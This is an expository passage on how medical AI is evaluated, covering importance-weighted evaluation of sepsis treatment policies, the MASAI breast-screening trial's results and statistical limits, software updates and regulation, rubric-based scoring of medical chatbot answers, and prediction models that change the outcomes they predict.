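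Σ π(a | s) × outcome(s, a) = Σ b(a | s) × [π(a | s) / b(a | s)] × outcome(s, a)

The sums run over the possible treatments. The right side is an average over what doctors did, with each outcome multiplied by π/b. So if we weight the recorded patients by π/b, we get the average for a policy that nobody followed. Over a whole stay, a patient's weight w is the product of the ratios for every decision. The AI Clinician's evaluation used a version that divides by the total weight:

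estimated value = Σ wY / Σ w

Y is the patient's outcome. The estimate requires the records to include everything that influenced both treatment and outcome. For each patient state, doctors must also have sometimes used every treatment the new policy would use.

Even when both conditions hold, a few patients can dominate the result. If the outcomes are independent and each has variance σ², the variance of the weighted average is

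σ² × Σw² / (Σw)²

An ordinary average of n patients has a variance of σ²/n. The two are equal when n is

(Σw)² / Σw²

which is the effective sample size.

Suppose a fixed policy recommends one treatment at each of ten decisions, and doctors choose that treatment half the time. A patient whose treatment differs from the policy's at any decision gets a weight of zero. The chance of matching all ten is 1 in 1,024, so about 10 of 10,000 patients remain, each with a weight of 1,024, and the effective sample size is about 10. If a fifth of such patients die, the standard error of the estimated death rate is 13 percentage points.

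Fewer patients still match as stays get longer. The treatment courses in the AI Clinician's data averaged 14.4 four-hour steps, and after 14 such decisions fewer than one patient in 10,000 would remain. Matches aren't independent, because a stable patient may get the same treatment all day, so more patients would remain in practice, but they would tend to be the stable ones.

### Two patients out of 500

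Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, report the effective sample size for each policy they tested. They trained a language model to imitate doctors' choices among the same kind of 25 combinations. The system draws eight suggestions from that model, and a separate program trained on patient outcomes picks among them. They also tried a small numerical model in place of the language model. The table includes an earlier study they cite, by Lee and colleagues (2024).

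| Policy | Patients | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical model that imitates doctors | 500 | 2.46 |
| Language model with outcome-based selection | 500 | 1.9 |
| Outcome-based program choosing alone | 500 | 1.09 |
| Learned policy in the earlier study | 2,531 | 3.33 |

Even the policy that only imitates doctors has an effective sample size below 3, because small errors multiply across decisions. Suppose the ratio π/b is equally likely to be 1.5 or 0.5 at each decision. The average weight stays at 1, but the average squared weight grows by a factor of 1.25 with each decision. For 500 patients, the effective sample size falls to about 54 after 10 decisions and about 6 after 20.

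Pei and colleagues used a doubly robust method to estimate the value of the language-model policy on a scale from −1 to 1. They estimated it at 0.881, compared with 0.667 for the doctors, with a confidence interval for the difference of 0.091 to 0.300. The interval was calculated with the fitted models held fixed, so it leaves out the uncertainty in training them. The correction for the models' errors also depends on very few patients, and a single patient carried two-thirds of the total weight for the language-model policy.

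The estimates for other policies show how badly the method can go wrong. Its estimate for a policy that picks treatments at random was −1.498, which is impossible on this scale. A second method, which relies entirely on predicted outcomes, estimated 0.395 for the same policy. Both methods estimated a higher value for the language-model policy than for the doctors, but they use the same outcome predictions, so their agreement is weaker support than two independent checks would be.

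### Why giving no treatment can look good

For most of the 500 versions in the 2018 paper, a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors had a higher estimated value than the doctors' treatment. In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) took this as a sign that something was wrong with either the model of patients or the evaluation.

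A small example shows how this can happen. Of 1,000 patients, 800 are moderately ill and 200 are severely ill. Among the moderately ill, 5% die whether or not they are treated, and doctors treat half of them. Doctors treat all of the severely ill, and 40% of them die, but 80% would die without treatment.

| | Death rate |
|---|---|
| Doctors' treatment | 12% |
| No treatment, as estimated from the records | 5% |
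| No treatment, if everyone really went without | 20% |

Evaluating the no-treatment policy gives zero weight to every patient who got a drug. Only the 400 untreated patients remain, and all of them were moderately ill. Weighting can't correct for the missing severe cases, because the records contain no untreated ones to count more heavily.

In their reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues gave the same explanation, that the estimate for no treatment uses only the healthiest patients. They denied that the AI Clinician's own score had this problem. They argued that if the method strongly favored healthy, untreated patients, the program would mostly recommend no treatment, but it recommended vasopressors more often than doctors did.

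The reply explains the no-treatment result but only partly answers the criticism of the AI Clinician. The program learned its doses from the table of states, and the team used the weighted score only to choose among the 500 versions and test the winner. A program can therefore recommend plenty of drugs and still get its score mainly from patients who were likely to survive. Comparing the patients who account for most of the weight with the rest would show whether this happened, but the reply doesn't include that comparison or an effective sample size.

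The paper reports that the program could choose only treatments that doctors had used reasonably often. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of the recorded decisions matched the program's recommendation. But 5% is a small share when a patient's treatment has to match repeatedly, and in the other 237 states the share was 5% or less.

The reply also checks the table of states by simulating 2.5 million patients. The simulated death rate was 22.47%, close to the real rate of 22.5%. But the simulated patients received the doctors' usual treatment, so the check provides little evidence of how patients would respond to the program's treatment.

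### What four-hour blocks hide

Jeter and colleagues also tried to reproduce the method, using one-hour blocks and data from 5,366 patients who had received both fluids and vasopressors. Their version had a high estimated value, but for one patient it recommended no treatment during hours of dangerously low blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues objected that this was a different model trained on a small part of the data, and that one patient proves little. The patient's doctors had tolerated a very low pressure for more than ten hours, which suggests something unusual was going on. Komorowski and colleagues also thought it was a mistake to leave out patients who had not received both treatments, since deciding whether to start a treatment is one of the hardest parts of care.

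The criticism of the four-hour blocks is stronger. Vasopressors work almost at once, so a patient's blood pressure can collapse and recover on the drug within one block. The block's summary may then show normal pressure alongside a vasopressor, and a program could learn to give the drug to people who don't need it. Komorowski and colleagues agreed that four hours was coarse and described it as a compromise with the available data. Pei and colleagues kept the four-hour blocks but paired the measurements at the end of each block with the treatment in the next one, so the measurements at least come before the treatment.

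Shorter blocks follow the patient more closely but make evaluation harder. Suppose a policy agrees with doctors in 90% of blocks and the matches are independent. Over 72 hours, the policy would match the doctors in every block for about 1,500 of 10,000 patients with four-hour blocks, but for only about 5 with one-hour blocks. Nanayakkara and colleagues used one-hour blocks and cut the number of treatment combinations to nine so that the records would contain enough examples of each.

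### Survival or blood pressure as the reward

Jeter and colleagues blamed part of the AI Clinician's behavior on its reward. Fluids and vasopressors raise blood pressure within minutes or hours but don't cure the infection. A program that learns only from survival at 90 days gets one signal for the whole stay, and that signal is noisy because strong patients can survive poor treatment and very sick ones can die despite the best care. The program may therefore never learn how the drugs affect blood pressure.

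Komorowski and colleagues replied that survival is what matters to patients. Randomized trials had found no difference in deaths between blood-pressure targets. The researchers cited trials in which better blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels went along with worse survival. Blood pressure is a stand-in outcome and, like the extra heartbeats in the heart-drug trial, it can improve while patients do worse.

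In *MEDR*, Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026) compared several rewards on hourly records from 7,501 patients with sepsis. The first reward depended on whether the patient left intensive care alive. They didn't use 90-day survival because a death 60 days after discharge may have nothing to do with the treatment, and could teach the program that stabilizing the patient was a mistake. The second reward was based on a standard score of organ failure, and the third combined the two.

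In their own method, medR, language models write the reward function. Its general form is

reward = γ × health after − health before − cost of treatment

Health is a score based on measurements such as blood pressure, with less weight on old readings, and γ is the discount factor. With the medR formula and no discount, a rise in the health score from 0.4 to 0.7 adds 0.3 to the reward once, however long the patient stays in intensive care. If the reward instead gave one point for every hour of normal blood pressure, a program could collect points by keeping a stable patient there. The cost term in medR discourages large doses that bring little improvement.

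| Reward used in training | Agreement with doctors, among survivors | Estimated score |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | 25.4% | −45.3 |
| Organ function | 27.5% | −13.1 |
| Both | 27.5% | −17.7 |
| medR, written by GPT-4 | 27.7% | −12.4 |

The doctors' own treatment scored −54.5. Every trained policy scored higher, though the one trained on survival alone scored lowest among them. Xu and colleagues calculated these scores with another reward function, written by the language model DeepSeek-R1, so the scores don't measure survival. If that function also rewards stable measurements, it favors policies trained on measurements. A policy's agreement with the doctors of surviving patients doesn't prove that its treatment is good either, since many of those patients would have survived other doses.

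The scores also come from importance weighting. The best policy agreed with doctors in about 28% of hours, which means few patients can have matched it for long. This makes the narrow confidence intervals that Xu and colleagues report hard to trust.

Their results are better evidence about how programs learn than about how to care for patients. Hourly measurements seem to give a program a clearer signal than a single outcome at the end. Xu and colleagues also check against survival by preferring reward functions that give higher totals to patients who survived and whose organ function stayed stable. That check has the same weakness as a surrogate index built from old records, since a new policy could improve the measurements without helping patients.

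### Staying close to current practice

Records are much more informative about small changes in treatment. Suppose doctors choose between two treatments equally often, and a new policy chooses the first 60% of the time. Each decision then has a weight of 1.2 or 0.8, and the average squared weight is 1.04. Over ten decisions, records from 10,000 patients give about as much information as 6,800 patients treated under the new policy would. For a policy that always chooses the first treatment, the equivalent number is only about 10. If the death rate is 20%, the standard error is about half a percentage point for the 60% policy and 13 points for the policy that always chooses the first treatment.

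Pei and colleagues applied a limit of this kind when they tested their language model on 571 patients at a hospital in Beijing. They blended each policy with the doctors' estimated behavior, so that no treatment became more than 20 times or less than a twentieth as likely as it was under the doctors. They also required an effective sample size of at least a tenth of the patients they used to set the blend. The policy's estimated advantage over the doctors was 0.058, with an interval from −0.043 to 0.172, so this more careful evaluation found no clear benefit. The blending may not explain why the advantage was smaller, because the patients were sicker than those in Boston and the policy controlled only vasopressors.

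A small change can also have a small effect, which hidden confounding could easily produce or conceal. A hospital that adopted such a change would still need to follow its patients.

In *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation*, Tang and Wiens (2023) propose filling some of the gaps in hospital records by asking clinicians what they think would have happened under a different treatment. Adding the answers as extra patients would bias the result. Suppose one patient survives and another dies, and either treatment would have led to the same outcomes. If a doctor adds an estimate only for the survivor, the data contain two survivals and one death, so the survival rate appears to be two-thirds instead of a half. To avoid this, Tang and Wiens divide each patient's weight between the real outcome and the estimates. Their method did better than ordinary importance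 weighting in toy problems and a simulator, even with imperfect answers. In a real hospital, though, the estimates would come from clinicians who share the beliefs that shaped the original treatment.

### From a learned policy to a trial

A policy learned from records is easier to apply to patients when it answers a narrower question. A 2025 study in JAMA, Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock (OVISS), used reinforcement learning to decide when to add a second vasopressor, vasopressin, to norepinephrine, the usual first one. According to *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* (2026), the learned policy added vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute, while doctors had waited until 0.37.

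*ABC'S of AI* (2026), a guide for clinicians, recommends caution because the estimated reduction in deaths was larger than earlier evidence suggests. Combined results from randomized trials of vasopressin and similar drugs gave an estimated risk of death 0.95 times the risk without them, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.04. However, those trials mostly tested whether the drugs help, while OVISS is about when to start vasopressin.

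One of the trials, VASST, offers some support for starting vasopressin early. *Timing of vasoactive agents and corticosteroid initiation in septic shock* (2022) reports 28-day death rates of 35.4% with vasopressin and 39.3% with norepinephrine alone, not a clear difference among 778 patients. But *Modulation of the Vasopressin System in Distributive and Cardiogenic Shock* (2026) reports that among patients who needed less norepinephrine at the start, 35.8% of the vasopressin group had died by 90 days, compared with 46.1% of the others. A benefit in one subgroup of a trial with no clear overall effect can easily be due to chance, but together with OVISS, it makes it a reasonable hypothesis that starting early helps.

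*Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) Cluster-Crossover Randomized Trial* (2025) describes a trial of when to add vasopressin, in which 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho switch between two strategies in a random order. Under one, doctors add vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reaches 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and under the other they wait until 0.4. The main outcome is death within 28 days. The hospital and the date determine which strategy a patient gets, so a doctor's impression of how sick the patient is can't influence the choice.

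The two thresholds lie on either side of the OVISS policy's median and usual practice. If the lower one saves lives, that will support earlier treatment in general, but not the particular doses a program would choose for each patient. A learned policy needs its own trial, and Komorowski and colleagues called for one in 2018. A year later they wrote that the AI Clinician was "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device.

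Such a trial would also depend on how doctors use the advice. The 2023 study of AI recommendations used 24 patient scenarios, some with AI Clinician doses close to what the original doctors gave and some with different doses. If doctors in a trial accept the program's advice only when they agree with it, patients in both groups will get nearly the same treatment, and the trial will show little about the doses.

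## AI in breast screening: results that take years

Komorowski and colleagues called for a trial of their sepsis program, and breast screening shows how long such a trial can take. MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a Swedish trial, enrolled its first women in April 2021 and published its main result in January 2026. The software's developers had trained it without such a wait, using more than 200,000 old examinations. They marked more than 10,000 cancers confirmed by biopsy, including some that radiologists had missed even though they were visible on an earlier scan.

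### How the trial sorted scans

European screening programs normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes the MASAI trial, in which half of the participants had this standard double reading and half had their mammograms read with AI. A computer randomly assigned each woman to a group after her scan. The women didn't know their group, but the radiologists did.

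In the AI group, a program called Transpara (version 1.7) gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the scans that scored 10, and one read the rest. The radiologists could see the score, and the program also marked suspicious areas on scans that scored 8 or above. They had instructions to recall women with the highest 1% of scores for further tests, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The trial therefore tested the software together with these rules and 16 particular radiologists, most of them experienced.

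The scores separated high-risk scans from low-risk ones well. Among the first 40,000 women in the AI group, about 7% of scans scored 10, and these contained 208 of the 244 cancers that screening found. That is one cancer in every 14 scans, compared with about one in 5,000 for scores of 1 to 7.

### Results in order of arrival

Workload figures came first because the researchers only had to count readings. They could count the cancers found at screening within weeks or months. The main outcome was interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a negative screening and before the next one. Measuring it required two years of follow-up for every woman.

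| Published | Measure | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Readings, first 80,000 women | 46,345 | 83,231 |
| 2023 | Cancers found per 1,000, first 80,000 women | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| 2025 | Cancers found per 1,000, all women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| 2026 | Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| 2026 | Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| 2026 | Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sensitivity is the share of all cancers diagnosed in the period that were detected by screening. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared.

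Lång and colleagues used the early results as a safety check. They expected standard reading to find about 5 cancers per 1,000 women, and could have stopped the trial if the AI group's rate had fallen to 3. A quick count in September 2022 showed 6.1, so they continued. The AI group also needed 44% fewer readings, which they estimate would save one radiologist 4.6 months of work.

The difference in detection wasn't quite statistically significant in 2023, but it was in the full trial. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) gives the final ratio as 1.29, with an interval from 1.09 to 1.51. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for interval cancers and covers 105,915 women.

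### Why finding more cancers may not help

Some breast cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused symptoms. Finding one is called overdiagnosis, and the woman may have surgery or other treatment that she didn't need. A count of detected cancers includes both overdiagnoses and early diagnoses that save lives, without separating them. In the 2023 results, the AI group had 60 in situ cancers, which haven't spread into surrounding tissue, compared with 38 in the other group. Many of these would never become dangerous.

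Interval cancers help because they are cancers that did show themselves. If AI-supported reading finds tumors that would soon have caused symptoms, fewer should appear in the next two years. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) gives the counts for two groups of almost equal size:

| | With AI | Standard reading | Difference |
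|---|---|---|---|
| Found at screening | 338 | 262 | +76 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 | −11 |
| Total | 420 | 355 | +65 |

Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared afterward. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers to begin with, and chance alone would rarely produce a gap of 65. Most of the extra cancers therefore probably wouldn't have surfaced within two years. Some may have been dangerous tumors that standard reading would have caught at a later screening, and others may have been harmless.

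Overdiagnosis also raises sensitivity, because every cancer found at screening counts as a success. If all 65 extra cancers were harmless, leaving them out would reduce the AI group's sensitivity from 80.5% to 76.9% (273 out of 355), and its advantage over standard reading from 6.7 percentage points to 3.1.

Encouragingly, the whole reduction in interval cancers was among the more aggressive invasive types, which matter most. The AI group had 43 of these, compared with 59 in the other group. For the remaining invasive interval cancers, which include the slower-growing luminal A type, the AI group had 32 and the other group 30. For in situ interval cancers, the figures were 7 and 4. But ScienceBlog's *AI Catches More Breast Cancers and Cuts Radiologist Workload by Nearly Half* points out that screening with AI also found 21% more low-grade luminal A cancers, with no matching fall in those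 found between screenings.

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, argues more confidently that the additional cancers suggest a real benefit, because most were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Earlier diagnosis should produce such cancers, but slow-growing tumors can look the same. The next screening round should be more informative. If AI only brought diagnoses forward, the AI group should have about 65 fewer cancers later.

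### Why 106,000 women were barely enough

The researchers designed MASAI to test non-inferiority, meaning that a new method isn't worse than the old one by more than a chosen margin. They set the margin at 20% more interval cancers, taking into account the work that AI would save. With 93 interval cancers under standard reading, a 20% increase would mean about 19 more. Chance alone can easily move a count of 93 by 10 or more, so the trial needed a great many women to distinguish a real increase of that size from chance.

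For two groups of equal size with a and b interval cancers, the 95% interval for the true ratio runs from roughly the observed ratio divided by a factor to the observed ratio multiplied by it. The factor is

exp(1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b))

With 82 and 93 cancers, the factor is 1.35. Dividing and multiplying the observed ratio of 0.88 by it gives an interval from 0.65 to 1.18, which matches the published one. The upper end is just below 1.20, so the trial passed. With a tenth as many women, the counts would have been about 8 and 9 and the interval about 0.34 to 2.3, too wide to rule out twice as many interval cancers with AI.

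By the same formula, two more interval cancers in the AI group would have raised the upper end of the confidence interval above 1.20. With 90 interval cancers in each group, the confidence interval would have been 0.75 to 1.34, and the trial would have failed to show non-inferiority even though the two methods had done equally well.

The trial doesn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval also includes ratios above 1. Hall (2026) reports in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* that Gommers and colleagues acknowledge the trial was "not powered to show superiority". If the true reduction is 12%, a trial would need about 1.1 million women to have an 80% chance of confirming it.

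A larger trial was recruiting by December, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026). CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that it will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years. A trial of that size would have roughly a 60% chance of confirming a 12% reduction if it had MASAI's design and cancer rates.

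### What two years leave open

Screening is meant to prevent deaths, but Sánchez notes that neither mortality nor overdiagnosis was an endpoint in any of MASAI's three analyses. Trials of mammography itself have followed women for more than a decade to measure deaths.

Interval cancers are therefore another stand-in outcome, but a much closer one than the number of cancers found. They could still mislead, as extra heartbeats did in the heart-drug trial. In The Cancer Letter's *Pooled analysis questions reliability of an endpoint used in multi-cancer detection trials* (2024), the researcher Hilary Robbins answers "Probably not" to the question of whether fewer late-stage cancers in a trial of a multi-cancer test would show that the test prevents cancer deaths.

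MASAI also covers a single screening round. In Hall's *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI* (2026), Wendie Berg, a radiologist at the University of Pittsburgh, says it isn't clear whether the benefits will last. One reason they might not is that radiologists may change as they get used to the software. Sánchez cites a before-and-after study of colonoscopy in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics adopted it and 22.4% afterward. This evidence is weak because other things may also have changed, but a trial of one round would not detect such an effect.

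Cost is another open question, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026). Even so, Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported that many Swedish regions had already started using AI in screening when the main result came out.

### A result for software that has been replaced

The last women joined MASAI in December 2022, so their two years of follow-up ended in December 2024. That same month, Transpara 2.1, the successor to the version tested in the trial, became available for clinical use, more than a year before the trial's main result appeared.

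In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (2026), Larsen, Lee and colleagues ran both versions on 117,709 Norwegian screening examinations from 2009 to 2018. The table shows how many scans in each category got the top score of 10. In MASAI, a second reader also examined scans with that score.

| Later result | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer found at screening | 642 of 737 | 689 of 737 |
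| Interval cancer | 90 of 200 | 89 of 200 |
| Recalled, but no cancer | 774 of 3,071 | 963 of 3,071 |

The new version gave the top score of 10 to more of the cancers that radiologists had found, but also to more of their false alarms. Among the 200 interval cancers, the score rose to 10 for 23 and fell below 10 for 24, so the total scoring 10 barely changed. Under MASAI's rules, the 24 women whose scores fell would have had their scans read by one radiologist instead of two. In 20 of those 24 cases, both of the original radiologists had also judged the scan negative.

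Lång and colleagues arranged to store MASAI's mammograms so that researchers could run later versions of the AI on them and compare the scores with the known outcomes, which takes far less time than a trial. This replay can show how the scores change, but not whether a radiologist who saw the new score and marks would have recalled the woman, or whether more false alarms would make radiologists ignore the marks. Larsen and colleagues say the new version's effect on recalls and false positives remains unknown. If a new version scores the stored scans at least as well, MASAI's result is a good reason to expect similar performance, but it doesn't measure the new version's performance.

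Regulators also rely on tests that are quicker than a trial. In the United States, Transpara 2.1 went through a 510(k) application, in which a company argues that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A law passed in 2022 lets companies include a predetermined change control plan in an application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The plan has three parts:

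- The changes the company intends to make.
- How it will develop and test them, including the results an update must achieve.
- An assessment of the benefits and risks.

If the FDA authorizes the plan, the company can release updates that follow it without a new application. For example, a plan might allow retraining on scans from a new type of machine, provided that sensitivity on a fixed set of scans falls by no more than one percentage point. The company therefore commits to a standard before it sees the results. But testing on stored scans takes days, while counting interval cancers takes two years, so each update still reaches patients before anyone knows its effect on them. Lång and colleagues therefore consider it essential to monitor the software's performance in use.

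### Instant scores for medical advice

Developers of language models can get medical feedback much faster by having doctors write down in advance what a good answer should contain. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) has 5,000 health conversations and a separate rubric for each, written by physicians. Each criterion carries positive or negative points. Another language model decides which criteria an answer meets, and

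score = points earned / maximum possible points

Suppose a rubric gives 10 points for advising emergency care, 5 for asking when the symptoms began, and −8 for recommending an unsafe dose. An answer that advises emergency care but also recommends the unsafe dose earns 2 of 15 points, or 13%. A developer can score thousands of answers this way in an afternoon and train a model on the scores. But the scores measure how well the answers match what physicians wanted to see, and no patient has acted on those answers.

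Good answers from a model may not improve the decisions of doctors who use it. Sánchez describes a randomized trial in which doctors worked through written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, which was not a significant difference. The model alone scored 92%. Sánchez searched for studies until August 2026 and found no other randomized trial of open-ended diagnosis.

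*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits to 15 clinics run by Penda Health, a company in Nairobi, Kenya. Some clinicians had a tool that checked their notes during the visit and warned them of possible mistakes. Physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Patients' reports of how they felt afterward did not differ by a statistically significant amount between the two groups.

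The avoided errors may still have mattered. Most people who visit a primary-care clinic recover anyway, so even a useful tool may have little effect on the average outcome. Suppose that without the tool, 4% of patients would still be ill after a week. If the tool prevents an error in 5% of visits, and one in 20 of those errors would have kept the patient ill, the share still ill would fall to 3.75%. A study would need about 94,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. A study based on reviewers' ratings needs far fewer patients, but the reviewers see only the records. If the tool leads clinicians to write fuller notes, the care may look better than it was.

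### Warnings that change what they predict

A medical warning can look wrong because people acted on it and prevented the harm, as with the outbreak forecast that prompted a vaccination campaign. Suppose a hospital's model flags 100 of 1,000 patients as each having a 40% chance of deteriorating. At first nobody sees the warnings, and the predictions are accurate. Then the hospital shows the warnings to doctors, who give the flagged patients extra treatment that prevents three-quarters of the deteriorations.

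| | Warnings hidden | Warnings shown |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 40 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Other patients who deteriorate | 18 of 900 | 18 of 900 |
| Share of deteriorations the model flagged | 69% | 36% |

The warnings prevent 30 patients from deteriorating, but the model now appears to overestimate risk by a factor of four and to miss most deteriorations. If the developer retrains it on the new records, it will estimate the risk for such patients at only 10% and may stop flagging them. If it does, doctors will stop giving the extra treatment, and 40 of every 100 such patients will deteriorate, as they did before the warnings.

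A harmful model can look better after deployment, as van Amsterdam and colleagues show in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025). Suppose a hospital treats 100 patients with fast-growing tumors, of whom 60 die, and 100 with slow-growing tumors, of whom 30 die. A model trained on these records correctly predicts worse survival for the first group. The doctors conclude that treating fast-growing tumors is futile and stop. But the treatment had been helping, and without it 90 of the next 100 such patients die. The model then looks better because the difference in survival between the two groups has grown.

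A common measure of accuracy is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen survivor, with ties counted as half. In this example it rises from 0.65 to 0.81, because a larger share of the deaths is now in the group the model classified as high-risk. A hospital that monitored only accuracy would see an improvement while 30 more people died. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also show that a model whose predicted risks are correct both before and after deployment is useless for guiding treatment. For example, if 40% of flagged patients deteriorate in both periods, the warnings haven't helped them.

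Breast screening is partly protected from this problem because a biopsy can confirm a cancer whatever the software predicted. However, a low score can still appear correct if it leads to a cancer being missed. In MASAI, a scan that scored below 10 had only one reader, who could see the low score, so a cancer on it was more likely to go unnoticed at screening. Such an error is discovered only when the cancer causes symptoms or shows up at the next screening, which is another reason to count interval cancers.

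Before deployment, a hospital can run the model without showing clinicians its predictions and compare them with what happens under existing care. After deployment, developers can record which patients received extra treatment and predict the outcome with and without it, but this is subject to the same hidden confounding as the sepsis records. Excluding treated patients has a similar problem.

The most reliable remedy is to withhold the warnings from some patients at random, but this will harm some of them. If the hospital in the first example hides a tenth of its warnings, 100 high-risk patients out of 10,000 patients overall will miss the extra treatment, and about 40 of those 100 will deteriorate instead of 10. In return, the hospital learns whether the warnings help and measures the model's true accuracy to within about 10 percentage points.

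Withholding AI from a control group is easiest to justify before anyone knows whether the system works. Women in MASAI's control group lost nothing by the standards of 2021, since they received the usual double reading without AI. As more regions adopt AI, fewer women will have their scans read that way, and researchers will find it harder to assemble a similar group to test the next version.
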